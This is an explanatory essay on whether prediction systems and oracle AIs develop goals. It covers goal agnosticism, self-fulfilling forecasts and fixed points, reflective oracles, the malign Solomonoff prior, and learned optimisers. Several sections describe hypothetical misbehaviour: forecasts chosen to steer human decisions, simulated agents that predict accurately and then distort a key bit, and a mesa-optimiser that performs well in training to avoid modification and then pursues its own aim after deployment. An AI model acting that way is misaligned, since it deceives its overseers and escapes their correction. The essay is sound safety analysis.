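Byrnes restricts what a system knows or computes. The forum writer porby argues instead that ordinary training on prediction already tends to produce a safe kind of system, which porby calls goal agnostic. The definition in porby's *FAQ* has two parts. First, it would be incorrect to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The best description of it as a rational agent is that it values only the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable agent that resists correction.

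To explain why both parts are necessary, porby imagines a machine with a two-way switch. The left setting runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the right runs DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, since everything depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is catastrophic. For a language model, the prompt acts as the switch, and porby compares it to a switch with $10^{500}$ positions, only one of which is DevilBot.

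The input-output description may look like the calculator trick, because one can describe any system as valuing its own outputs. porby accepts this, but counts a system as qualifying only if every attempt to describe it with unconditional preferences about the world fails.

Suppose a network learns to predict two players, one of chess and one of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess player's preferences influence the network's predictions in a chess game, it predicts a bad move, its loss rises, and training weakens that influence. Training therefore makes the preferences conditional on which game is being played. When the training data includes computer programs, laboratory records, thousands of games and millions of human writers, practically no preference about the world would suit every case.

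porby argues, much as Langosco's commenter did, that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for sacrificing some accuracy now for more later. The text is already written, so the network's predictions can't make later words easier to predict. If two words are equally likely to come next, predicting 50% for each gives an average loss of 1 bit. If the network shifts this to 60% and 40% as part of some longer plan, the average loss rises to 1.03 bits, and no later gain offsets the increase. Under reinforcement learning that rewards the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, such a plan could increase the total reward.

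This is a good argument about training pressure, and it fits how people make predictors. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* noted that developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate; they don't give an agent the task of making its predictions match reality. porby concedes that some network could predict perfectly in training while hiding another goal, but thinks training is very unlikely to find such a network, because it would have penalised the goal while the network was still too weak to hide it.

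A network isn't goal agnostic if it learns to predict one particular person in every situation, because it then takes on that person's preferences about the world. It also isn't goal agnostic if people train or prompt it to produce only disastrous sequences. A network with an enormous amount of room for internal computation is riskier too. In porby's extreme case, the network makes each prediction by simulating a world of conscious beings, one of whom might guess the world's purpose. porby also suspects that the fine-tuning that turned GPT-4 and Claude 2 into assistants moved them slightly away from ideal goal agnosticism. Later models have had much more reinforcement learning, so the argument from prediction applies to less of their training.

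The condition about random sampling also has a gap, because users don't choose prompts at random. They look for settings that make the model useful, and many want something that pursues a task persistently. A setting with a one in $10^{500}$ chance of coming up under random sampling may be easy to reach by describing it in a sentence. porby agrees that people can make such a system do bad things, and claims only that it doesn't tend towards them by default. porby still thinks misuse would make a strong one riskier than nuclear weapons. A commenter on the *FAQ* added that people could lose control of a very powerful goal-agnostic system by accident.

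## The view that a predictor which models its own influence makes its forecasts come true

The argument that a predictor is only a formula assumes that announcing a forecast doesn't change the event. In the 2011 thread, a critic with the username roystgnr pointed out that this stops being true once people use the forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the next observation

Suppose a predictor has read the data $y_1$ to $y_4$ and forecasts the next item, $y_5$, with a rule $f$ that takes only past data as input. It prints the forecast $x_5$, and people act on it. The true $y_5$ now depends on $x_5$ as well as on the earlier data, so the old rule gives wrong answers, however good it was before. A predictor that keeps learning will eventually adopt a rule that allows for the effect of its own forecast:

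$$x_n=f(y_1,\ldots,y_{n-1},x_n)$$

The forecast appears on both sides, so the predictor has to find a fixed point, a value that $f$ returns when given that same value. In this setting, roystgnr noted, a fixed point is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, roystgnr gives three examples of how much a forecast can affect what it predicts. The stock market might be steadier in a world without oracles than on the day after everyone hears a superintelligent forecast. A list of people likely to kill someone tomorrow will be longer if the police are going to read it and raid those people's homes. The chance of a third world war may be higher if governments that believe a high forecast respond with arms races or pre-emptive strikes. Such forecasts can still be accurate. For example, the list could be accurate because the raids provoke some of the killings.

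This persuaded the commenter who had defended the box that a predictor which "notices" itself in the outside world could print forecasts that make themselves true, for instance by stopping people from preventing the predicted events. The commenter had first thought Solomonoff prediction was immune, because an uncomputable formula can't include a model of itself, but decided that a computable approximation might not be.

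Another participant explained that the problem is easy to miss because a predictor can control events without taking any actions. It determines what it predicts, and other facts depend on that prediction. This is correct, but it is also true of a thermometer whose reading determines whether the heating comes on. The participant added that anything we would call intelligent cares about certain facts, and that a predictor would care about the accuracy of its forecast. That is a separate premise, which doesn't follow from roystgnr's equation.

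### The derivation of 1 goal from 1 equation

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, gave a more formal version. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, drew on an old draft by Daniel Dewey and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A powerful predictor $P$ reads a very large amount of data about the real world.
2. Nearly all its weight ends up on one model of the world, $M$. If $M$ is accurate, it contains a model of $P$ and of the people who ask $P$ questions.
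3. The probability $P(d)$ of some future data $d$ is then roughly the weight of $M$ if $M$ outputs $d$, and zero otherwise.
4. What $M$ outputs depends on how the people in it react to $P$'s answer, so $P(d)$ depends on the predicted effects of announcing $P(d)$.
5. $P$ therefore "selects" predictions that make themselves accurate, and it has an implicit goal that the world should match them.

Muehlhauser called the result surprising, since a predictor only applies Bayes' rule and doesn't even search through its possible outputs.

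The first four steps need only an accurate model of a world in which people react to forecasts. They lead to an equation. Let the world function $U(p)$ be the true probability of an event once the predictor has announced $p$ and people have reacted. A predictor that models all this correctly, and announces what it computes, must print a $p$ that satisfies

$$p=U(p)$$

The fifth step adds an assumption. If the equation has one solution, the predictor has nothing to select, just as someone who solves $x=8-x$ doesn't select 4. If it has several, each would come true if the predictor issued it, and the equation doesn't rank them. Deriving a goal requires a further rule that ranks some solutions above others because of their effects.

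### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a predictor publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, most customers leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 0.3. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, customers rush to withdraw, and the chance is 0.95:

$$U(p)=\begin{cases}0.3 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 0.95 & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

| Forecast announced | True probability afterwards | Expected log loss in bits |
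|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Both 0.3 and 0.95 are fixed points, so a predictor that only has to satisfy $p=U(p)$ may print either. A prediction-seeking agent would print 0.95, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one. It would also prefer the false forecast of 0.6 to the correct forecast of 0.3, because causing a run lowers its loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

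A predictor without that preference still has to reach one of the two solutions. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simple method in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The predictor starts with a guess, works out what would happen if it announced that guess, takes the result as its new guess, and repeats. In the bank example, a first guess of 0.4 leads to 0.3, where the method settles, while a first guess of 0.6 leads to 0.95. The first guess determines the outcome, and the method never compares 0.88 with 0.29. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than choosing the fixed point with the best score. They still think the safest oracles would forecast only things they can't influence, because a fixed point reached in this way may also be bad.

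An agent that maximises accuracy usually doesn't output a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* for scores such as log loss, which reward honest forecasts when the forecasts have no effect. For a broad class of randomly chosen smooth world functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

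Their own bank example shows why. It uses a smooth curve,

$$U(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected log loss, about 0.47 bits, so someone might expect an accuracy-seeking agent to be indifferent between a safe bank and a failing one. But the agent can do better by exaggerating. A forecast of about 0.97 raises the true probability to about 0.94 and cuts the loss to 0.36 bits. At the other end, the best it can do is to announce roughly 0.055, which gives a true probability of 0.086 and a loss of 0.43. It therefore announces 97% and makes a run more likely than an honest forecast of 90% would. Exaggeration pays more at this end because customers react more strongly to a small change in the forecast.

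The phrase "makes its forecasts come true" describes two different systems. The repeated-guess method ends with an exactly self-fulfilling forecast but has no preference among such forecasts. The agent prefers predictable futures, and that preference often makes its forecasts slightly wrong.

### When every forecast is right, or none is

Suppose someone asks for the probability that they will go out tonight, and then goes out with whatever probability the predictor states. Then $U(p)=p$, so every forecast is correct and consistency doesn't favor any of them. An accuracy-seeking agent would announce 0 or 1, which both have zero expected loss, instead of 0.5, which has an expected loss of 1 bit.

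At the other extreme, suppose drivers all take the motorway when the forecast chance of a jam is below 0.5 and all avoid it otherwise. Then $U(p)$ is 1 for $p$ below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. The predictor fails here for the same reason it fails on Putnam's sequence. The agent's best forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit, even though the motorway will then certainly be clear.

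If $U$ is continuous (has no jumps), a fixed point exists. Since $U(p)$ is a probability between 0 and 1, the graph of $U$ starts on or above the line $y=p$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts over many outcomes. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used the theorem to argue against the claim that social scientists can't make correct public predictions. Simon's example was an election poll that influences voters.

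A correct forecast may be far from what would have happened without one. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the charity to predict the gift. Whatever the charity predicts, the donor gives £1 less. The only accurate prediction is zero, so a charity that predicts accurately gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

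Subtracting £1 has this much effect because the gift otherwise follows the prediction pound for pound. If the gift moved by only 50p for each pound by which the prediction differed from £1,000,000, and the donor then subtracted £1, the accurate prediction would be £999,998. So the damage depends on how much people's behaviour changes with the forecast, and the essay accepts that few real donors behave like this one.

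The paper argues that forecasts are more dangerous when they prompt people to try something new. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit asks for next year's figure. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that some disaster is coming, give up and close the company. If the answer is ten million, the owner may put everything into the one risky project that could earn that much. Either forecast could then come true. In a more exotic case, the digits of the forecast encode advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit. The forecast would be self-fulfilling even though the predictor never aimed for a superintelligence, but the predictor would need a very good model of the world to find such a forecast.

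A predictor that models its own influence doesn't have to print a fixed point. A participant in a 2012 discussion suggested that it could answer "LOOPY" when the result varies too much with the forecast. It would give that answer in the first bank example, because the chance of a run could be either 0.3 or 0.95. Customers might well panic when they read "LOOPY", so the answer would still have an effect. But the rule for printing it depends only on how far apart the possible results are, not on whether panic follows.

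### Whether a predictor can contain itself

A common objection is that a predictor cannot predict itself. To forecast the bank run, it would have to forecast its own forecast, which would require simulating itself making that forecast, and so on until it ran out of memory.

This would stop a predictor that could only simulate itself in full. A predictor that knows the shape of $U$ can solve the equation directly, as one solves $x=8-x$ without trying numbers. It can also use a crude model of itself, such as "the forecasts on this website are usually right".

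A failed simulation may even lead towards a fixed point. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John Maxwell imagines a predictor that underestimates its own computing power. It simulates a weaker copy, which simulates a still weaker one, until the copy at the bottom crashes. The copy above predicts what people would do after a crash and announces that prediction. The next copy predicts how people would react to the announcement, and so on up to the real predictor. Each layer applies $U$ once more, so a deep stack has the same effect as the repeated-guess method. In the drivers' case, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1 from layer to layer, so the real predictor's forecast would depend on whether the number of layers was odd or even.

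The other objection is that a Solomonoff predictor weighs only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so no hypothesis can describe a world that contains it. This is correct, so the 2012 derivation doesn't apply to Solomonoff's exact formula. The objection is weaker for a bounded predictor, which is an ordinary program and can therefore appear inside other programs.

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) regard the same limitation as a serious flaw because real environments contain other systems as powerful as the predictor. They address it with a *reflective oracle*. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device, unrelated to oracle AI, that answers questions no program could answer. An ordinary oracle for determining which programs halt can't answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.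 A reflective oracle can answer them because it sometimes answers at random.

### How a reflective oracle avoids the paradox

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The program may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer either way, with any odds.

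A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program never outputs 1 if the oracle always answers yes, and always outputs 1 if the oracle always answers no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random at that value, so its answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

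Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that an oracle exists that satisfies these conditions for all such programs at once. The proof uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions that can take a range of values at a single point. In the drivers' example, this range fills the jump at 0.5. If the drivers learn the forecast only through the oracle's yes or no, the chance of a jam at that point can take any value from 0 to 1, so a forecast of 0.5 can be correct. Real drivers who can read the number and don't randomise their choices can still make every forecast wrong.

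A version of Solomonoff prediction that uses a reflective oracle is itself a program with access to the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor show that its predictions converge to the truth in every environment that such a program can compute. In one of these environments, which always outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, the predictor learns to give each bit a probability of one half, which is correct.

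To apply this to the bank, suppose the customers ask a reflective oracle whether the chance of a run is above 0.5, and panic if it answers yes. Let $x$ be the probability of a yes. The chance of a run is then $0.3+0.65x$, and three values of $x$ satisfy the oracle's conditions:

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Chance of a run | Why the answer is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | below 0.5, so it must answer no |
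| about 0.31 | 0.50 | equal to 0.5, so it may answer at random |
| 1 | 0.95 | above 0.5, so it must answer yes |

The definition of a reflective oracle permits oracles that lead to the bank's survival as well as ones that lead to its failure, and it has no term for how predictable the result is. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove something similar for games. For every Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. This is good evidence that self-reference alone doesn't produce a preference for accurate or predictable outcomes, because the predictor here fully models its own influence and that still doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

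The later paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the construction by proving that there is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use that same predictor. Building such a predictor is a separate problem. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world has no reflective oracles, and they expect real predictors to be uncertain about the results of calculations they can't finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a program can approximate some of these oracles, giving answers that eventually stop changing. However, it describes the assumption that all players consult the same oracle as hard to justify. If the bank's customers and its predictor used different oracles, their expectations might not match.

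### Predict-O-Matic and the dualist reply

In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine that learns by something like gradient descent. An engineer in the story argues that an answer isn't separate from the observation it predicts, so the probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, is the probability of an event given that same event, which is 1. If this were right, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of no bank run would each come true if made. The machine would then be in the $U(p)=p$ case, where every forecast is right, and would have no reason to prefer one forecast to another.

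John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine doesn't have its answer while it is still computing it. He starts from the premise that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include an object called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, without marking it as "me". He calls such a machine dualist, after the idea that mind and world are separate.

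Maxwell compares such a predictor with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and plans to say so in a column. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell until the shares were no longer overvalued, and so looks for something to write that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argues that this check is an extra step, which a program that takes in data and prints a forecast doesn't perform unless someone builds it in or training produces it.

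Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought training would produce at least part of it. Training tends to favour simple models, and a network that stored its prediction method twice, once for making forecasts and once for modelling itself, would be needlessly complicated. He expected the trained network to use the same machinery for both, and so to have something like a self. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program doesn't compress its own source code unusually well just because it runs that code. Hubinger replied that training simplifies the network, which contains both copies, rather than the data.

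Hubinger's argument gives a reason to expect good self-models in networks that get enough data about themselves. But shared machinery would only make $U$ easier to compute. A network could model exactly how its forecast affects the bank and still have no rule that selects 0.95 over 0.3. Whether training adds such a rule depends largely on whether the network's forecasts can affect the data used to score them in training.

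In the comments, Demski raised a different objection, that the machine may settle into fixed points even if it never searches for them. He imagines a person who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to follow the answer. This makes the person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still, until the forecasts are self-fulfilling even though neither the person nor the machine was trying to make them so. A machine that predicts this process might output the final result immediately.

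Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, gave a small model of this effect in the same thread. On each round a machine predicts A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that the odds are fixed and unaffected by its predictions, estimates them from the record, and draws each prediction at random according to its estimate. If it predicts B with frequency $q$, then B happens with frequency

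$$q+0.01(1-q)$$

which is always a little higher than $q$ until $q$ reaches 1. The estimate drifts upwards until the machine practically always predicts B.

This counts as selection for consequences, since the effects of predicting B favour B, even though the machine has no model of itself and no preference for accuracy. The dualist reply therefore doesn't rule out drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts in a system that keeps learning from a world it influences.

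The drift in Kosoy's example is extremely slow, though. After $n$ rounds, the expected share of A is roughly proportional to $n^{-0.01}$, so halving it takes about $10^{30}$ times as many rounds. If predictions of A came true only half the time, halving it would take four times as many rounds. The effect is serious only when some forecasts are much more self-fulfilling than others.

Maxwell concedes in a follow-up that self-fulfilling forecasts don't require self-awareness, and adds a case with two machines. Machine 1 predicts the future by discarding stories that conflict with its beliefs. Suppose it believes that machine 2's forecasts always come true, and knows that someone will ask machine 2 about the bank and publish the answer. Machine 1 then discards every story in which machine 2 is wrong, leaving only those with self-fulfilling forecasts.

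In the bank example, suppose machine 2 will answer either "run" or "no run", machine 1 considers the two equally likely, and customers treat these answers as forecasts of 1 and 0. "Run" would come true 95% of the time and "no run" 70% of the time. If machine 1 assumes that machine 2 is infallible, it discards the cases where the answer turns out wrong, and so gives "run" a probability of 0.95/1.65, or about 58%. That assumption alone shifts its forecast towards the more self-fulfilling answer. With a realistic estimate of machine 2's error rate for each answer, machine 1 would have no reason to favour "run".

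Maxwell had offered a prize to the first commenter who could clearly explain how a dualist machine might go wrong, and Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the machine's world model includes a metal box on someone's desk that always chooses the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. The model doesn't identify this box as the machine. The owner asks how likely it is that their digital records will survive for 100 years. That depends on how well the owner protects the records, which depends on the box's answer. The less safe the records seem, the more the owner will rely on paper, and the more paperclips they will need. The machine therefore predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that would be self-fulfilling. That number is then the correct forecast, so the machine prints it.

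The machine is that box, so its belief about the box is now true. It has behaved like an agent that wants paperclips, though its forecast contained no error and it never scored a future by how accurate its forecasts would be. The preference comes from a hypothesis about the box. Once the machine gives that hypothesis most of its weight, each new forecast supports it. The example doesn't explain how the hypothesis would first gain that weight, since a record of ordinary forecasts would contain no sign of an interest in paperclips. The hypothesis would have to gain it in some other way, for example by fitting the earlier data but making different predictions later.

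## The view that goals enter through the hypotheses a predictor weighs

Bunthut's example did not explain how a hypothesis about an agent with odd aims could dominate a predictor's forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested a way in a 2016 blog post. Some of the programs that a Solomonoff predictor weighs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those. If these beings work out that people elsewhere use such a predictor to make decisions, they could make their universe output those people's data correctly for years, so that the program simulating it keeps its weight, and then change a bit they care about.

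This is the malign-prior argument. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out step by step and answers many objections.

### Why a detour can be the shortest program

Xu uses an analogy to explain how the shortest program for our data could simulate somebody else's universe, odd as that seems. The analogy is an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which every letter of code must be written ten times, while text inside quotation marks is written normally. Python's `exec` command runs any text as code, so a 1,000-letter program that would take 10,000 letters to write directly takes only slightly more than 1,000 when it is put in quotation marks and passed to `exec`. Nearly every long program is shortest when written this way, which also bypasses any safety features the awkward language has.

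A program could also predict indirectly, by simulating a universe. To predict what a person types next, it could simulate the room, the Earth, our universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. A program that simulates a whole universe can be shorter than one that simulates only the room, because a universe may start from much simpler conditions. The prior does not penalize the longer running time.

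### What the agents would have to do

First, some short program must produce agents. Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life. The rules take about 4 bytes in the most compact version Xu found, a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid takes 8 bytes, and an instruction to read one cell at long intervals takes perhaps 2. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The weak point is the starting pattern, because nobody has shown that intelligent life would evolve from one that small.

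The agents also need a motive to influence forecasts, which might be to gain resources wherever people use the prior. If the agents found that their own physics was simple, they could conclude that their behaviour affects forecasts in those places. In Xu's most dramatic case, people use the predictor to decide which program to write and run next, and the agents get people to choose the agents as that program.

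Finally, the agents must control the place in their universe from which the program reads its output. Xu gives an example in which we are the agents. A program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could make that program print whatever we liked by moving iron. Because the program is long, it has very little weight, so agents would look for simpler places to control and would send their message through many of them at once.

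### The arithmetic of weights

Suppose the honest program, which simulates our universe and reads our sensor, has 500 bits, and the agents' program has 480. Both have printed all the data so far. Their weights then stand in the ratio

$$\frac{2^{-480}}{2^{-500}}=2^{20}\approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

If these two programs hold nearly all the weight, the honest one has about one millionth of it. When the important bit comes, the agents' program prints 1 and the honest program prints 0, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of about one in a million. If the agents' program were 520 bits long instead, it would shift the forecast by only about one part in a million.

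The dispute is therefore about where each program spends its bits. The figures here are invented, but they show the main items:

| What the program must specify | Honest program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| A universe and its starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
| Where in that universe to read the output | 300 | 60 |
| That the agents choose to take part and control that place | – | 40 |
| Which predictor's data they copy | – | 180 |
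| Total | 500 | 480 |

The longest part of the honest program is the part that locates our observations. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the Solomonoff prior has no built-in assumption that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer. The data could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, and the program needs bits to rule those out.

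Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the agents also have to pick out our planet. He partly changed his mind because they would only consider planets where someone makes decisions, which leaves far fewer to choose from. Xu estimates that the agents save about 30 to 40 bits by considering only important decisions in universes that use a universal machine on which the agents' own universe has a short program. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, and only one universe in a million to one in a billion might use such a machine. People in this debate call the saving the "anthropic update".

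However, the agents can't tell which place in their universe the program reads to produce its output, because its printing instructions have no effect on the universe it simulates. Critics think that guessing correctly would take more bits than the agents save. Defenders reply that an advanced civilisation could control many places that are simple to specify, and that a program that reads one of these is still likely to be shorter than one that reads an ordinary camera on Earth.

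A third competitor is a program that searches simulated universes for important uses of the predictor and prints the data, with no agents involved. It would get much of the same saving and would have no plan to flip a bit later. If it had 470 bits, it would outweigh the agents' program by about a thousand to one. Wyeth makes the related point that the agents have to evolve by themselves, because a program that had to spell out what intelligence is could use that description to point directly at our predictor.

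A small change in the table reverses the result. If finding a place the agents control takes 90 bits instead of 60, their program has 510 bits and the honest one is 1,024 times heavier. Nobody can estimate these lengths to within ten bits, and switching to another universal machine could change them by far more. The argument is a good reason to think that agents hold some of the weight, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they hold most of it or almost none.

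### Whose goal it is

The Solomonoff formula has no goal in any version of this view. Only the agents choose bits for their effects on our world. Similarly, if someone lies to a pollster to move the average, the average serves the liar's purpose, even though the pollster only calculated it.

According to this argument, the predictor is only a formula, but that doesn't make its output safe, because agents simulated inside one of its hypotheses choose outputs for their consequences. Unlike a prediction-seeking agent, these agents value accuracy only until they reach the bit they want to change. Byrnes ran into the same problem when he removed Solomonoff induction from his list of self-unaware oracles.

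### What a wrong forecast costs the agents

If the true bit is 0, the agents' program has printed a false bit, and the predictor eliminates that program. The predictor's log loss on that bit is 20 bits, and afterwards the honest program has nearly all the weight.

Such errors can't happen often. When the honest program has a share of $2^{-20}$, the predictor's total log loss from then on is at most 20 bits, however many other programs contain agents. Giving the true bit a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to that loss, so the predictor can make at most two mistakes that bad.

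Commenters on Wyeth's essay disagreed about how reassuring this is. One argued that bounds on total error make such a predictor trustworthy, even if it considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Another replied that a program with goals can wait as long as necessary before making its false prediction. The bound limits how many such predictions the program can make but not when it makes them, and a single one could be enough to cause serious harm if people base an irreversible decision on it.

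The agents could also choose distortions that lose them less weight. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and they push the forecast to 50%. (A group of programs that print different bits can express a probability between them.) They lose 0.71 bits of weight on average, so a lead of 20 bits would last for about 28 such distortions. They might even lose nothing. If people ask what would happen under two plans and the agents give a false, gloomy forecast for one, people will avoid that plan and never learn that the forecast was wrong. In the bank example, agents who want a bank run can push the forecast to 0.95, which then comes true.

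### Whether such agents could or would do it

A common objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) makes a similar argument: if agency takes ten extra bits to describe, the hypothesis loses a factor of 1,024 in prior weight. Xu answers that the betrayal needs no code of its own, because the agents think of it themselves. That is correct, but the program still has to produce the agents, and the ten bits for agency should be weighed against the bits saved in locating our data.

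nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a harder problem. The agents live inside an ordinary program, so they can't compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical predictor would favour fast programs, and theirs has to run a whole universe full of irrelevant galaxies. There is also a loop. If the simulated predictor runs the agents' own program, the simulation contains a copy of the agents that runs more slowly than they do. When the copy at last reaches the moment at which the predictor reads its output, the agents themselves have long since passed that moment.

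One reply compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess what the government looks for in an adviser without building a copy of the government and hiring ten clones. nostalgebraist responded that approximate knowledge may not be enough, because small errors can change the whole outcome in a system that refers to itself.

Reflective oracles would remove part of this difficulty. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts belong to the class that the predictor weighs. One of them could copy every forecast until a chosen moment and then diverge. But a hypothesis that only copies the predictor predicts exactly as well as the predictor does, so its share of the total weight never rises above its starting value. If the hypothesis takes 30 bits to describe, that share starts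 at about one in a billion. Agents gain influence only by predicting better than the mixture as a whole.

Agents who could do all this might still choose not to, because simulating other universes takes computation they could use for things they value in their own. Agents from different universes would also want different bits changed, and their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that the shortest such program could outweigh all the others, or that a hundred groups could each act with a 1% chance. Wyeth adds that the agents must evolve early, since specifying a very late date can take many bits, and that wanting to influence universes one can never visit may be a philosophical mistake. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

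### Penalising slow programs

In the form of the *speed prior* that Xu describes, a program of length $|p|$ that runs for $t$ steps pays a further $\log_2 t$ bits:

$$2^{-(|p|+\log_2 t)}=\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t}$$

The agents' program has to run until life evolves, and then until that life has simulated us. With invented running times, the comparison might look like this:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus time penalty |
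|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' universe | 480 | $10^{110}$ | 845 |
| Honest simulation of our universe | 500 | $10^{100}$ | 832 |
| Shortcut that predicts only our data | 700 | $10^{12}$ | 740 |

The agents were 20 bits ahead of the honest program and are now 13 bits behind it. Both are far behind the shortcut, which simulates no universe at all. But the penalty is mild, since even $10^{100}$ steps add only 332 bits. If the best shortcut were 10,000 bits long, the two universes would still be ahead of it.

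A bounded predictor has a stricter rule. If it is limited to $10^{12}$ steps, it never runs either universe, so the original argument doesn't apply to it directly. Bengio and colleagues expect a similar effect in the predictor they propose, because limited computing power favours theories that take less computation to use. For example, people predict the behaviour of large molecules with chemistry rather than the more general quantum physics, because the quantum calculation would take too long.

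Ruling out programs that simulate universes doesn't rule out agents. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's point that a fast program can contain slower ones. A quick way to solve a classification problem may be to search for a neural network and use whatever the search finds. Requiring the network to be fast could make the search take longer, so the quickest program overall may use a network that wastes some time. That extra computation could serve some other purpose.

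### An honest oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the Solomonoff prior isn't essential to the argument. In his story, humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands. People ask an honest oracle how likely their president would be to approve of each choice ten years after making it. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run, that they probably far outnumber real ones, and that it is therefore probably in one. It also concludes that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens', so they would show the president disapproving after a war and approving after a surrender.

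Suppose the oracle assigns a probability of 0.999 to a simulation, and that in reality the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of surrender with probability 0.2. Its answers are then about 0.001 for war and 0.999 for surrender. Humanity surrenders in response, even though the oracle has reported its probabilities honestly.

Matolcsi finds two faults. The first is that the oracle takes seriously simulations that contain only itself and its inputs, while a farmer in the surrendered territory has good reason to think that farmers exist. The second, larger fault is in the question. People should care about probabilities weighted by what is at stake, because a choice made in reality affects vastly more than one made in a simulation that takes little compute. If the real decision matters a million times as much, the weighted probabilities are about 0.90 for war and 0.20 for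 surrender.

This version avoids the disputed bit counts and could apply to a bounded predictor that reasons about simulators without running them. It relies on other doubtful premises, such as those about the number of simulations and the ability to infer what their makers want. A review posted with Xu's essay uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the danger applies to any powerful system that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which universes would simulate it. Matolcsi himself says that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

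### From programs to trained networks

The same worry arises in a more ordinary form for trained networks. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is the standard treatment. Training searches through possible networks for one with a low loss, and the network it finds may itself search through options and rank them by its own measure. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser. If its measure differed from the training objective, and it understood that it was in training, it might perform well so that training would not change that measure, and then act on it after deployment.

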